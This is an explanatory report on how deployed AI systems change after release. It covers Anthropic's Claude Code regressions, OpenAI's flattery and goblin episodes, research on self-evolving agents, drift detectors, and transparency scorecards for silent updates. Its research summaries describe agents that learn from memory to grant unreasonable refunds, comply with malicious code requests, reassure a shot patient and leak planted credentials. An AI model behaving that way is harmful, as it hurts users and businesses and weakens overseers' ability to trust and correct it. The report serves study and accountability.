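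On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse answers and much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, and enough of them complained that Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

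The next change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that its reasons for each edit stay available. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the error. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

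Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

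There are some signs of improvement. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the underlying service for developers was unaffected. Better monitoring of the servers should make this possible, though the company does not say that its new tests were the reason. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models were not to blame. The gain for users of Claude Code was small. Neither the evaluations nor staff use reproduced the problems at first, and 47 days passed between the first change and the last repair, compared with 44 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the faults began at different times, and the faulty prompt lasted only four days.

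The prompt change failed much as OpenAI's update had a year earlier. A suitable test was possible, but Anthropic did not run it before release. Anthropic had promised in 2025 to run continuous tests on its production systems, but tests of the servers alone could miss all three of these changes. None of the changes would have required a new entry in a model card for Opus 4.6, one of the affected models. A separate card for Claude Code could have recorded the new default effort and the new prompt correctly, but it would have wrongly stated that the software cleared old reasoning once.

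Anthropic's motives are harder to establish than the dates of its changes. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning to save itself money rather than to shorten waits. Anthropic does mention cost, but as a saving for users who resume a session. It also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the weights even when a new default setting gives users less carefully reasoned answers, so a promise about "the model" covers less than users may assume.

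Anthropic has now promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more staff use the exact version customers receive. Outsiders can confirm little of this, but it did publish the dates of all three changes and the version numbers of the repaired software, so users can work out whether past work was affected.

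### What OpenAI did after the flattery update

OpenAI made more promises than Anthropic in 2025, and some are easier to check. It promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, give its testers' impressions more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

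On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released 24 days later on 27 October, included new measurements of emotional reliance and used the 15 August version for comparison.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later case, in which a vague impression did lead to a check. OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after another increase with GPT-5.4.

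ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was strongest in responses to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality. They received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everyone else. A reward signal for that personality had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, probably in part because developers reused the model's own answers as training examples.

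OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal from training. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still had the habit, so the company added an instruction against it in Codex, its programming tool. Each of these models had a new version name, so none of these changes was a silent update. OpenAI did take a tester's small observation seriously enough to follow it up with a count, which it had not done in April 2025. The count did not lead to a quick repair, perhaps because the goblins were mostly harmless. No sensible schema would have included a field for goblins in advance.

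The clearest test of the promise to announce limitations came in October 2026. OpenAI brought a model called GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October and published a safety report the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on false statements, mental health, deception of users and performance in cases that users had flagged. On 29 October it changed Luna under the same name, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. An addendum appeared that day too, and Infobae reports that it contained unfavourable results:

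| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

These are OpenAI's own tests of answers to questions about physical and mental health, and higher scores are better. The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score was about 0.97. If the old score was equally precise, the fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The addendum charted these error rates without giving exact figures.

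This is a clear improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and published too little about what had changed. Someone who read the addendum on 29 October could distinguish two versions of Luna by date and see that the newer one was worse in several respects. OpenAI released it anyway. That may still be consistent with the promise to block launches over behaviour, since a company might reasonably accept small declines in some areas for shorter and less flattering answers. But readers could not judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. According to Infobae, the technology site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's release note had no sample conversations and no comparison of how much the two versions flattered people.

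## Experiments with agents that learn from their own work

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act, for example by searching files, running code or issuing a refund. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots changed because the companies changed them. An agent can also change through its own work, even if the model's weights stay the same.

The commonest route is memory. After each task, the software stores some account of what happened. Before a later task, it retrieves the entries that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

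y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the new task, M(x) is what the software retrieves, π is the model with its fixed weights, and y is the output. The memory M belongs to the stored state s(t) and grows with use. An agent can also write a small program and keep it as a tool, adopt a tool from the internet, or revise its own instructions and the order of its steps, which together make up its workflow. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a stateful agent, which keeps information between turns, from a self-evolving one, which updates such material as it runs.

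### What an Agent Card contains

Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an open standard that lets agents from different suppliers pass work to each other. Each agent publishes a record called an Agent Card, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as a "self-describing manifest". According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must include the agent's name, a description, a version, the addresses and protocols for reaching it, its capabilities, its input and output formats, and a list of its skills. A card may also name the provider and carry a digital signature.

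The "capabilities" are mostly technical, such as whether the agent can send notifications. Other agents read the "skills" to decide where to send work, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. The card suits this purpose, but none of these fields covers what the agent has stored. The omission is deliberate, since the protocol lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This is sensible because an agent's memory may hold customers' private data.

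Suppose that a shop uses an agent whose card gives version 1.0 and one skill, answering questions about orders and returns. The agent stores each action with the customer's rating and counts 90 out of 100 or more as a success. Its first four conversations might go like this:

| Customer's message | Agent's action | Rating | Card afterwards | Successes in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the warranty? | Explains policy | 75 | Version 1.0 | Explain 0 of 1 |
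| My book arrived torn | Refunds | 96 | Version 1.0 | Explain 0 of 1, refund 1 of 1 |
| I wore these shoes for a year and want my money back | Refunds | 98 | Version 1.0 | Explain 0 of 1, refund 2 of 2 |
| What is your exchange policy? | Offers a refund | 95 | Version 1.0 | Explain 0 of 1, refund 3 of 3 |

A second shop installs the same agent, but its customers give high ratings to clear explanations. That agent explains the policy when asked about exchanges. The two agents have identical cards, weights and system prompts, but different histories. A signature would show that nobody had altered the card, which is true in both shops. Adding a hash of the memory would show that the agents differ, but the hash would change after every conversation and would not show which changes matter.

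The example is based on a simulation that Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran a customer service agent for 100 rounds, with another model playing the customer, and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

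A mismatch in the paper's appendix weakens this result. The simulated conversation is about refunds, but the evaluator prompt describes a shopper who gives high scores only to a sales representative who lies about a drone. Readers therefore cannot tell exactly what feedback the agent learned from.

### Four routes to worse behaviour

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-directed change that leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. The table gives their main before-and-after results for memory and workflow, and the effect of adding a short cautionary instruction.

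| Agent and measure | Before | After | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refuses malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory: carries them out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Seven models with invented histories: act against users' or the business's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Coding agent with revised workflow: refuses malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
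| Coding agent with revised workflow: carries them out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent with memory used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. It worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and drew strategies from them. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. About a quarter of its answers were counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

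The comparison changed the prompt as well as the memory. Before the practice, the prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also instructed the model to learn from its stored experience and use it. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore come from that instruction. The mitigation supports this, because instructing the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself reversed part of the fall.

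For the invented histories, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model three past successes and three failures. In one medical case, a person had been shot, and the agent responded with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply because that approach had earned good ratings before. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without memory. The 71.8% measures how easily a misleading history can sway a model, not how often ordinary work would produce such a history.

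The revised workflow came from AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organise an agent's steps. After 20 rounds of improvement on harmless programming problems, the workflow had the model write three solutions and combine them through a selection step. With malicious requests, that step could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful. An inspector could have read an accurate description of the workflow and found nothing wrong, because only a test with harmful requests would have exposed the problem.

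To test how agents make and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent was prompted to write a tool for a harmless task, then given a similar but riskier task where it could reuse the tool. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the riskier tasks. Flaws in the tool accounted for 34.5 percentage points and careless use of a sound tool for the other 31.

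The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to check for danger raised this to 69.0%. The two tool experiments show a weakness in how agents acquire tools, but they do not measure drift, because neither compared the same agent before and after a period of learning.

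Finally, the team tested models trained on problems or practice tasks that the models or their software had generated. These models became less safe, and repeated tests over 200 training steps showed a gradual decline, unlike the sudden change in the refund agent. One agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Of the four routes, only this one would change a hash of the model's weights.

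### Better controls in 2026

Zhao and colleagues gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. On BrowserART, a test of agents that use a web browser, the share of harmful tasks the models carried out rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 23%. Because any long addition to a prompt might distract a model from its safety training, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's memories with equally long system instructions in a further experiment. GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful tasks with the memories but only 38% with the instructions, which suggests that the memories' content mattered more than their length.

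The researchers also examined answers that had changed from safe to unsafe. Most of the memories involved contained advice on how to complete tasks, and none of that advice covered when to stop. Others only helped the agent format its output correctly, which accounted for 5% of GPT-4o's changed answers on BrowserART and 38.9% of Claude's on a household robot test. In those cases the agent had previously failed to do harm because it was not capable enough, so part of the apparent loss of safety is a gain in ability.

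Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless tasks more often. The problem did not go away in runs of about 800 steps, though all of these runs were in simulated settings.

Another difficulty is that an agent's work may become riskier over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant 1,867 emails from one employee's mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also did so for an assistant without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

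The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same probe set of 40 requests against each copy, without letting the requests alter it. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a stored entry. In one kind of failure, a clinic's assistant answers a diabetic patient with details from another diabetic patient's records.

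The violation rate usually rose as memory accumulated, but the memory's design made a large difference. Systems that searched widely through old entries reached rates of about 30% to 50% in two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office. The rate for a system that kept only recent entries stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot test. Rates were lower for a random set of harmless requests but showed the same upward trend.

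Learning can also cost an agent skills it already had. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, let an agent revise its workflow to handle difficult customer service tasks. It added more and more checks, some of which rejected perfectly good actions. The researchers compared this with a method that minimises

L(R) + λΩ(R, R_previous)

where L(R) is the error on new tasks with workflow R, Ω measures how far R departs from what worked before, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With GPT-5.1 revising the workflow, the agent completed 41.8% of simple tasks after ordinary learning and 52.8% with the penalty. It also did better on the difficult tasks, 33.4% against 23.9%, so preserving old skills did not come at the expense of new ones.

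Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found improvement rather than deterioration in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They gave seven open-weight models up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request in the same session, and every model became safer. The share of safe responses rose from 82.9% to 91.8% in the smallest improvement and from 5.7% to 57.8% in the largest. They hypothesize that the earlier tasks put the model more fully into the role of a careful agent.

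This conflicts with the memory studies. On Agent-SafetyBench, earlier tasks made Sun and colleagues' models about 8 points safer on average, while stored experience made Zhao and colleagues' models about 2 to 7 points less safe on the benchmark's web tasks. A likely reason is that the two teams gave their models different material, though neither study compared the two kinds of history directly. Sun and colleagues kept the whole conversation, and found that the users' requests contributed more to safety than the agent's responses. Zhao and colleagues stored condensed lessons about completing tasks. Sun and colleagues' result shows that a test on a fresh agent can underestimate safety as well as overestimate it, but it covers only a single session, so it is not evidence that an agent stays safe over months.

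### Attempts to detect drift

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, presents a detector for persona drift, in which a coding agent gradually forgets a user's instructions, repeats mistakes or claims agreements that nobody made. The detector needs no access to the model's weights, which users of hosted models do not have. It compares each message from the user with 25 sentences describing good working habits and 35 describing bad ones, then calculates

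drift(q) = score⁺(q) − score⁻(q)

Here q is the user's message, and each score is the average similarity between q and the three closest sentences of that kind. If the result is low, the software adds a warning to the agent's input.

This detector measures what the user writes, not what the agent does. If the two shops used it with the same sentences, a question about exchanges would get the same score in both, even though one agent explains the policy and the other offers a refund. The detector may recognise a request that invites bad work, but detecting a change in the agent is a different task.

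The reported accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Wang gives an AUC of 0.92 on 100 hand-written messages, half of them acceptable and half not. The figure was 0.84 before Wang added ten sentences based on messages the detector had misclassified in the same set. Wang acknowledges that 0.92 is therefore not an estimate of performance on new messages. In the abstract, Wang claims 0.83 on messages from real coding sessions, but writes in the section on that test that the results are still to come.

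Wang also tested whether the warnings improved the behaviour of six models. The warnings made the models significantly better at resisting fabrication but had no significant overall effect on the other three measures. Refusal of destructive commands appeared slightly worse. Wang has not yet followed agents through a long period of real use, which a claim to detect drift would require.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' detector addresses the problem more directly because, before an agent answers, it examines the memory entries the agent has retrieved. It caught 97% of the violations that memory caused in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office. Its combined scores for sensitivity and precision, 0.69 and 0.57, imply that only about 54% and 40% of its warnings, respectively, were correct. The detector could still be useful if a warning only makes the agent answer without memory or ask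 a person to check.

Scanning each memory separately would miss some problems. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a group of slightly biased memories can change an agent's behaviour before any one of them triggers a safety filter. The shop agent's memories are all true, since customers did give those refunds high ratings.

Tests on saved copies of an agent's state seem more promising. Shao and colleagues recommend a tamper-proof log of every change the agent makes to itself, saved versions that have passed safety tests, and a way to restore them. In their refund simulation, tests every ten rounds would have found the change at round 60, and the operator could have restored the memory from round 50. A machine-readable policy could limit the damage in the meantime, for instance by capping refunds.

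### How much applies to products in use

In 2026, several products, including ChatGPT, keep memory across sessions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, also has a memory feature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, cites Microsoft's instructions for managing it. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer, keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and writes.

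A product can keep memory without rewriting its tools or workflow or retraining itself. The results on workflow revision and self-training come from research systems, so they are weaker evidence about the products people now use.

The closest test of a real product is Al-Tawaha and colleagues' work on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. They planted fake credentials on the computer and filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about software work. They then gave the agent 20 plausible jobs, each involving a saved procedure that could expose the credentials. They searched the agent's replies, files and logs for the planted text, so the results did not depend on another model's judgement.

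Leaks became more common with longer memories in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, so the same model can behave quite differently in different software. No agent pointed out the danger. But with 20 jobs, a rate of 10% means only two leaks, and newer models may do better.

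The direction of these results probably holds for agents that keep large, searchable memories, because it appears across many models and several designs. The rates do not carry over, because the researchers invented most of the histories and chose tasks that made failures easier to observe. Real users also correct mistakes, delete memories and change what they ask for. A convincing field study would follow such users for months and run the same probe set on saved copies of their agents' memories.

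A better schema could still help buyers see whether an agent gets worse as it accumulates experience. An Agent Card, or a longer record linked to it, could describe how the memory works and report test results for an empty memory and for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of standard history. Those results would not show that one shop's agent had learned to refund worn shoes. The shop would need to test its own agent to find that out, and the provider would have to let the shop copy the memory and run the tests without adding to what the agent remembers.

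## Model cards and system cards for hosted language models

Many businesses build agents and chatbots on a language model that another company hosts. They send the model requests through an API (application programming interface) but never hold its files. To learn how the model performed in safety tests, they usually have to rely on its developer's model card or system card.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record that accompanies a trained model. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They worried that an average can hide poor results for some groups, such as darker-skinned women in face recognition, so they asked developers to report results for each group. Developers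 also use a version field to state which version the card describes and how it differs from earlier ones. Users can match a known bug to the right version if the developer gives every change a new version number.

A system card covers a whole deployed product, including the safeguards around the model. According to *AI Transparency Atlas*, GPT-5's card covers attacks by outside testers, biological and cybersecurity risks, and sycophancy. The same review found 947 different section names in documents from five leading developers and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety tests. Many model cards therefore lack the common format that makes a schema useful.

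### A scorecard for changes after release

Even a thorough card may describe a different model from the one customers are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could detect such a mismatch. The study scored nine providers that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also scored seven hosts that run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

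The scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the retirement of old models, safety tests, repeatable answers, and support for outside monitoring. Another four questions apply only to hosts. Abraham and Bucknall drew their answers from public documents, terms of service, archived web pages and ordinary API access.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
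|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents how to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders link an API response to tests of the served version | 0 |
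| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. The questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so it was scored out of 35, and its 22 points were a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's. Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but customers cannot match those results to the model they are using.

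One author scored all the providers. The other then audited the evidence for each score but did not score independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples to them. It is unclear how many of the nine providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, because Abraham and Bucknall write four but the code in the same sentence gives three.

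A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the provider may still record every change internally. Meta's low score may partly reflect limited access, since its API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. The scorecard shows that outsiders would struggle to recognise a silent update, but it does not measure how often such updates happen.

### How the results compare with a broader index

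*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, release and monitor their models. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond before the scores became final. These checks make the scores more reliable than a single rater's.

Abraham and Bucknall are only partly right to cite the index as evidence that disclosure after deployment is among the weakest areas. The low post-release averages are for usage data (25%) and impact (29%). Questions about release, which include changelogs and versioning rules, average 69%, one of the highest results in the index. All 13 companies publish a changelog.

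The two studies disagree less than they appear to from these numbers. The index awards a point for having a changelog, while the scorecard also assesses its contents. Abraham and Bucknall found that providers record new models and prices much more consistently than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Wan and colleagues found that six companies, including DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI, had no published protocol for versions. According to the scorecard, these four all use versioned names, but a dated name is of limited use without a rule for when it must change.

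The rankings differ sharply for some companies. AI21 scored 66 in the index and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI had the most points on the scorecard and AI21 came eighth. The index gives a lot of weight to training data and computing power, so a company can do well by explaining how it built a model even if it publishes little about later changes. The index's evidence is also about a year older, and some companies may have changed their practices since.

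Amazon's answers show how information about model versions can disappear. In 2024, it committed to notifying customers of new versions of its Titan text models and giving them time to switch. In 2025, it answered that it does not publicly disclose its versioning protocols for the newer Nova models, although its Bedrock service labels each model with a lifecycle stage.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. Yet the index assessed Granite 3.3, while the risk scores that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct. They may have quoted only part of IBM's answer, but the quoted scores alone don't show how Granite 3.3 performed.

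### From an answer back to the safety tests

Abraham and Bucknall borrow the term "chain of custody" from the handling of legal evidence, where a court wants to know that the item in the laboratory is the one police found at the scene. An auditor of an AI system similarly wants to know that the tested system is the one now in use.

To find out which safety results apply to an answer from GPT-5 through the API, an auditor must first identify the snapshot that produced it. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so this is fairly easy if the auditor requests one by name.

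The next step is to find the results for that snapshot. GPT-5's 40-page system card has scores for many categories of harmful content, but it calls the systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that matches either name to a dated snapshot. OpenAI could fix this by adding one field that links each name to its snapshot.

The auditor then needs evidence that the running system is the snapshot in question. The API returns a model name, but that name is only OpenAI's claim. No public method lets the auditor confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters match the ones OpenAI tested. Adding a field to the card would not solve this, because OpenAI would fill it in too.

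An auditor also needs to know which rules applied, because whether a refusal counts as correct depends on what the provider forbids. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, so the auditor cannot tell which edition governed the tests or whether the same one applies now. This problem seems the easiest to fix, since a dated archive of old policies would largely solve it.

Anthropic comes closest to fully linking its test results to the model customers use. For models since Claude 4.6, it documents that each identifier always refers to the same snapshot, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall still give Anthropic only partial credit. Some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This may be a sensible way to estimate the worst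 case, but it does not measure the model customers use. Anthropic also has no public method for confirming which model is running.

None of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using, so users could not tell which version they had. Only Mistral listed chatbot changes in its developer changelog. A regulator who sees ChatGPT give a dangerous answer cannot assume that a hospital's program would get the same answer through the API, because the version, system prompt or filters may differ.

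### One name, ten releases

DeepSeek's API shows how much a model can change while its name stays the same. The alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and over 19 months it had ten documented releases. In one of them, DeepSeek switched both deepseek-chat and its programming alias, deepseek-coder, to a new combined model, V2.5. It kept the old names so that existing programs would continue to work.

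DeepSeek disclosed these updates in release notes that connected them to named versions, so a developer who read the notes could work out which model had answered on a given day. But a company that tested deepseek-chat in May 2024, filed the results and never looked at the notes would later have been relying on tests of a model it no longer used. To avoid this, it would have to record the release as well as the alias and repeat the tests after each change.

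Google's automatically updated aliases point to the latest stable version of Gemini, and Groq redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Customers may wrongly assume that the model hasn't changed because the name they use for it hasn't.

The same model can also differ between companies on the same day. Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Hosts may also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits per number, and this can change its answers. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq runs the same model without disclosing the format. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this information for each model, which suggests that the others could too.

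Platforms also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Someone who checked only Anthropic's list in June would have concluded that the model was out of use.

### Replicate's content hashes

Replicate identifies each model version it hosts by a hash of that version's contents, and keeps old versions available under their own hashes. Someone who tests a model in March can write down the hash and request the same version in September. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host. They argue convincingly that since a working commercial service can do this, the lack of binding elsewhere is not mainly a technical problem.

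They also write that an evaluator can verify that the two versions are identical bit for bit. That is true if Replicate runs the version whose hash it displays. But they describe no way for a customer to recompute the hash from the files in use, so the customer still has to trust Replicate. Even so, the hash is more useful than an ordinary version name, because an inspector with access to the servers could check it exactly. The scorecard barely reflects this advantage, since Replicate scored three out of four on the questions for hosts, the same as five other hosts.

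A provider that keeps its weights secret could publish a hash of them without revealing them, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. But the hash would not cover the system layer. The provider could loosen a filter, send easy requests to a smaller model, reduce the main model's reasoning time or replace the tokenizer without changing the hash.

A separate hash for each part would help. Software could produce a list like this invented one automatically with each release:

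| Part | Hash in March | Hash in September |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| System prompt | c21e | 90bd |
| Filter | 44d0 | 44d0 |
| Tokenizer | b8e5 | b8e5 |

With a published list of hashes, an outsider could see that only the system prompt had changed, even if its text remained secret. But the hash would change whether the provider had corrected a spelling mistake or told the model to agree with everything users write, so someone would still have to test the behaviour or read the prompt. The list also would not show which server had handled a particular request.

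### Terms of service that discourage outside tests

Outsiders who cannot inspect a system can still send it a probe set, but the provider's contract may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, which means measuring a model on standard tests. Cohere, which did well on the rest of the scorecard, forbids use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, one of the hosts, has a similar ban.

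The terms of the other five providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to develop or support competing products. Abraham and Bucknall argue that a provider could plausibly apply such a clause to benchmarking, so they score it the same as an explicit ban. This makes the count of six somewhat misleading, because a university researcher who publishes a safety test is not obviously building a competitor. A cautious university lawyer might still advise against the test.

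Their main example of enforcement also involves a competitor. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that companies enforce these clauses, but it is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. This would remove legal uncertainty for testers and place little burden on providers, who could still stop rivals from copying their models. The safe harbour would not give testers access to the weights or the system prompt.

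### Three triggers for disclosure

AI rules often require a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change, without defining how much a system's behaviour must change to qualify. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own obligation.

| Trigger | Event | Provider's obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
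| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger fills the clearest gap because it does not depend on tests detecting the change. It would have required Anthropic to announce the length limit it added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026, even though the company's own tests had shown no decline. Users who were getting worse answers would then have known that the limit was a possible cause.

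OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users would have been harder to detect, because new training is not on the list of components. The drift trigger might have detected it, but only if some of the prompts could elicit flattery. Anthropic's first routing fault in 2025 would not have triggered a report on the day it began, because the company did not know anything had changed.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that the thresholds depend on judgements about which behaviours matter, and they do not try to settle them. In its simplest form, a threshold rule is

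|S(new) − S(reference)| > τ

where S is a test score and τ is the largest change a provider may make without triggering the obligation. Take a threshold of 2 percentage points and five updates that each lower the refusal rate by 1.5. If the provider compares each version with the one before it, no update triggers anything, although refusals have fallen by 7.5 points in total. If it compares each version with the last fully evaluated one, the second update triggers a new evaluation. The choice of reference version can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

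Chance can also make an unchanged model appear to have changed. If a model gets 80% of questions right on average, two tests with separate random sets of 1,000 questions will give scores more than 2 points apart about a quarter of the time. Using the same questions in both tests or asking more of them reduces these false alarms, but a longer test costs more, and it may have to be repeated every week if the provider updates its service that often.

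Another objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A provider that knows the test questions can keep its scores on them steady while the model changes in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders test the model with secret ones. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. Secret questions make it harder for a provider to challenge a result it thinks is wrong.

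The component trigger avoids most of these difficulties, but providers would have more to report. A strict version would require an entry even for a corrected comma in a system prompt, and readers might miss the important changes among hundreds of trivial ones. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the proposal because it raises their costs, exposes them to more audits and limits their freedom to make changes quietly. The concerns about costs and audits are reasonable if the rules are badly drawn, but the purpose of the rules is to limit quiet changes.

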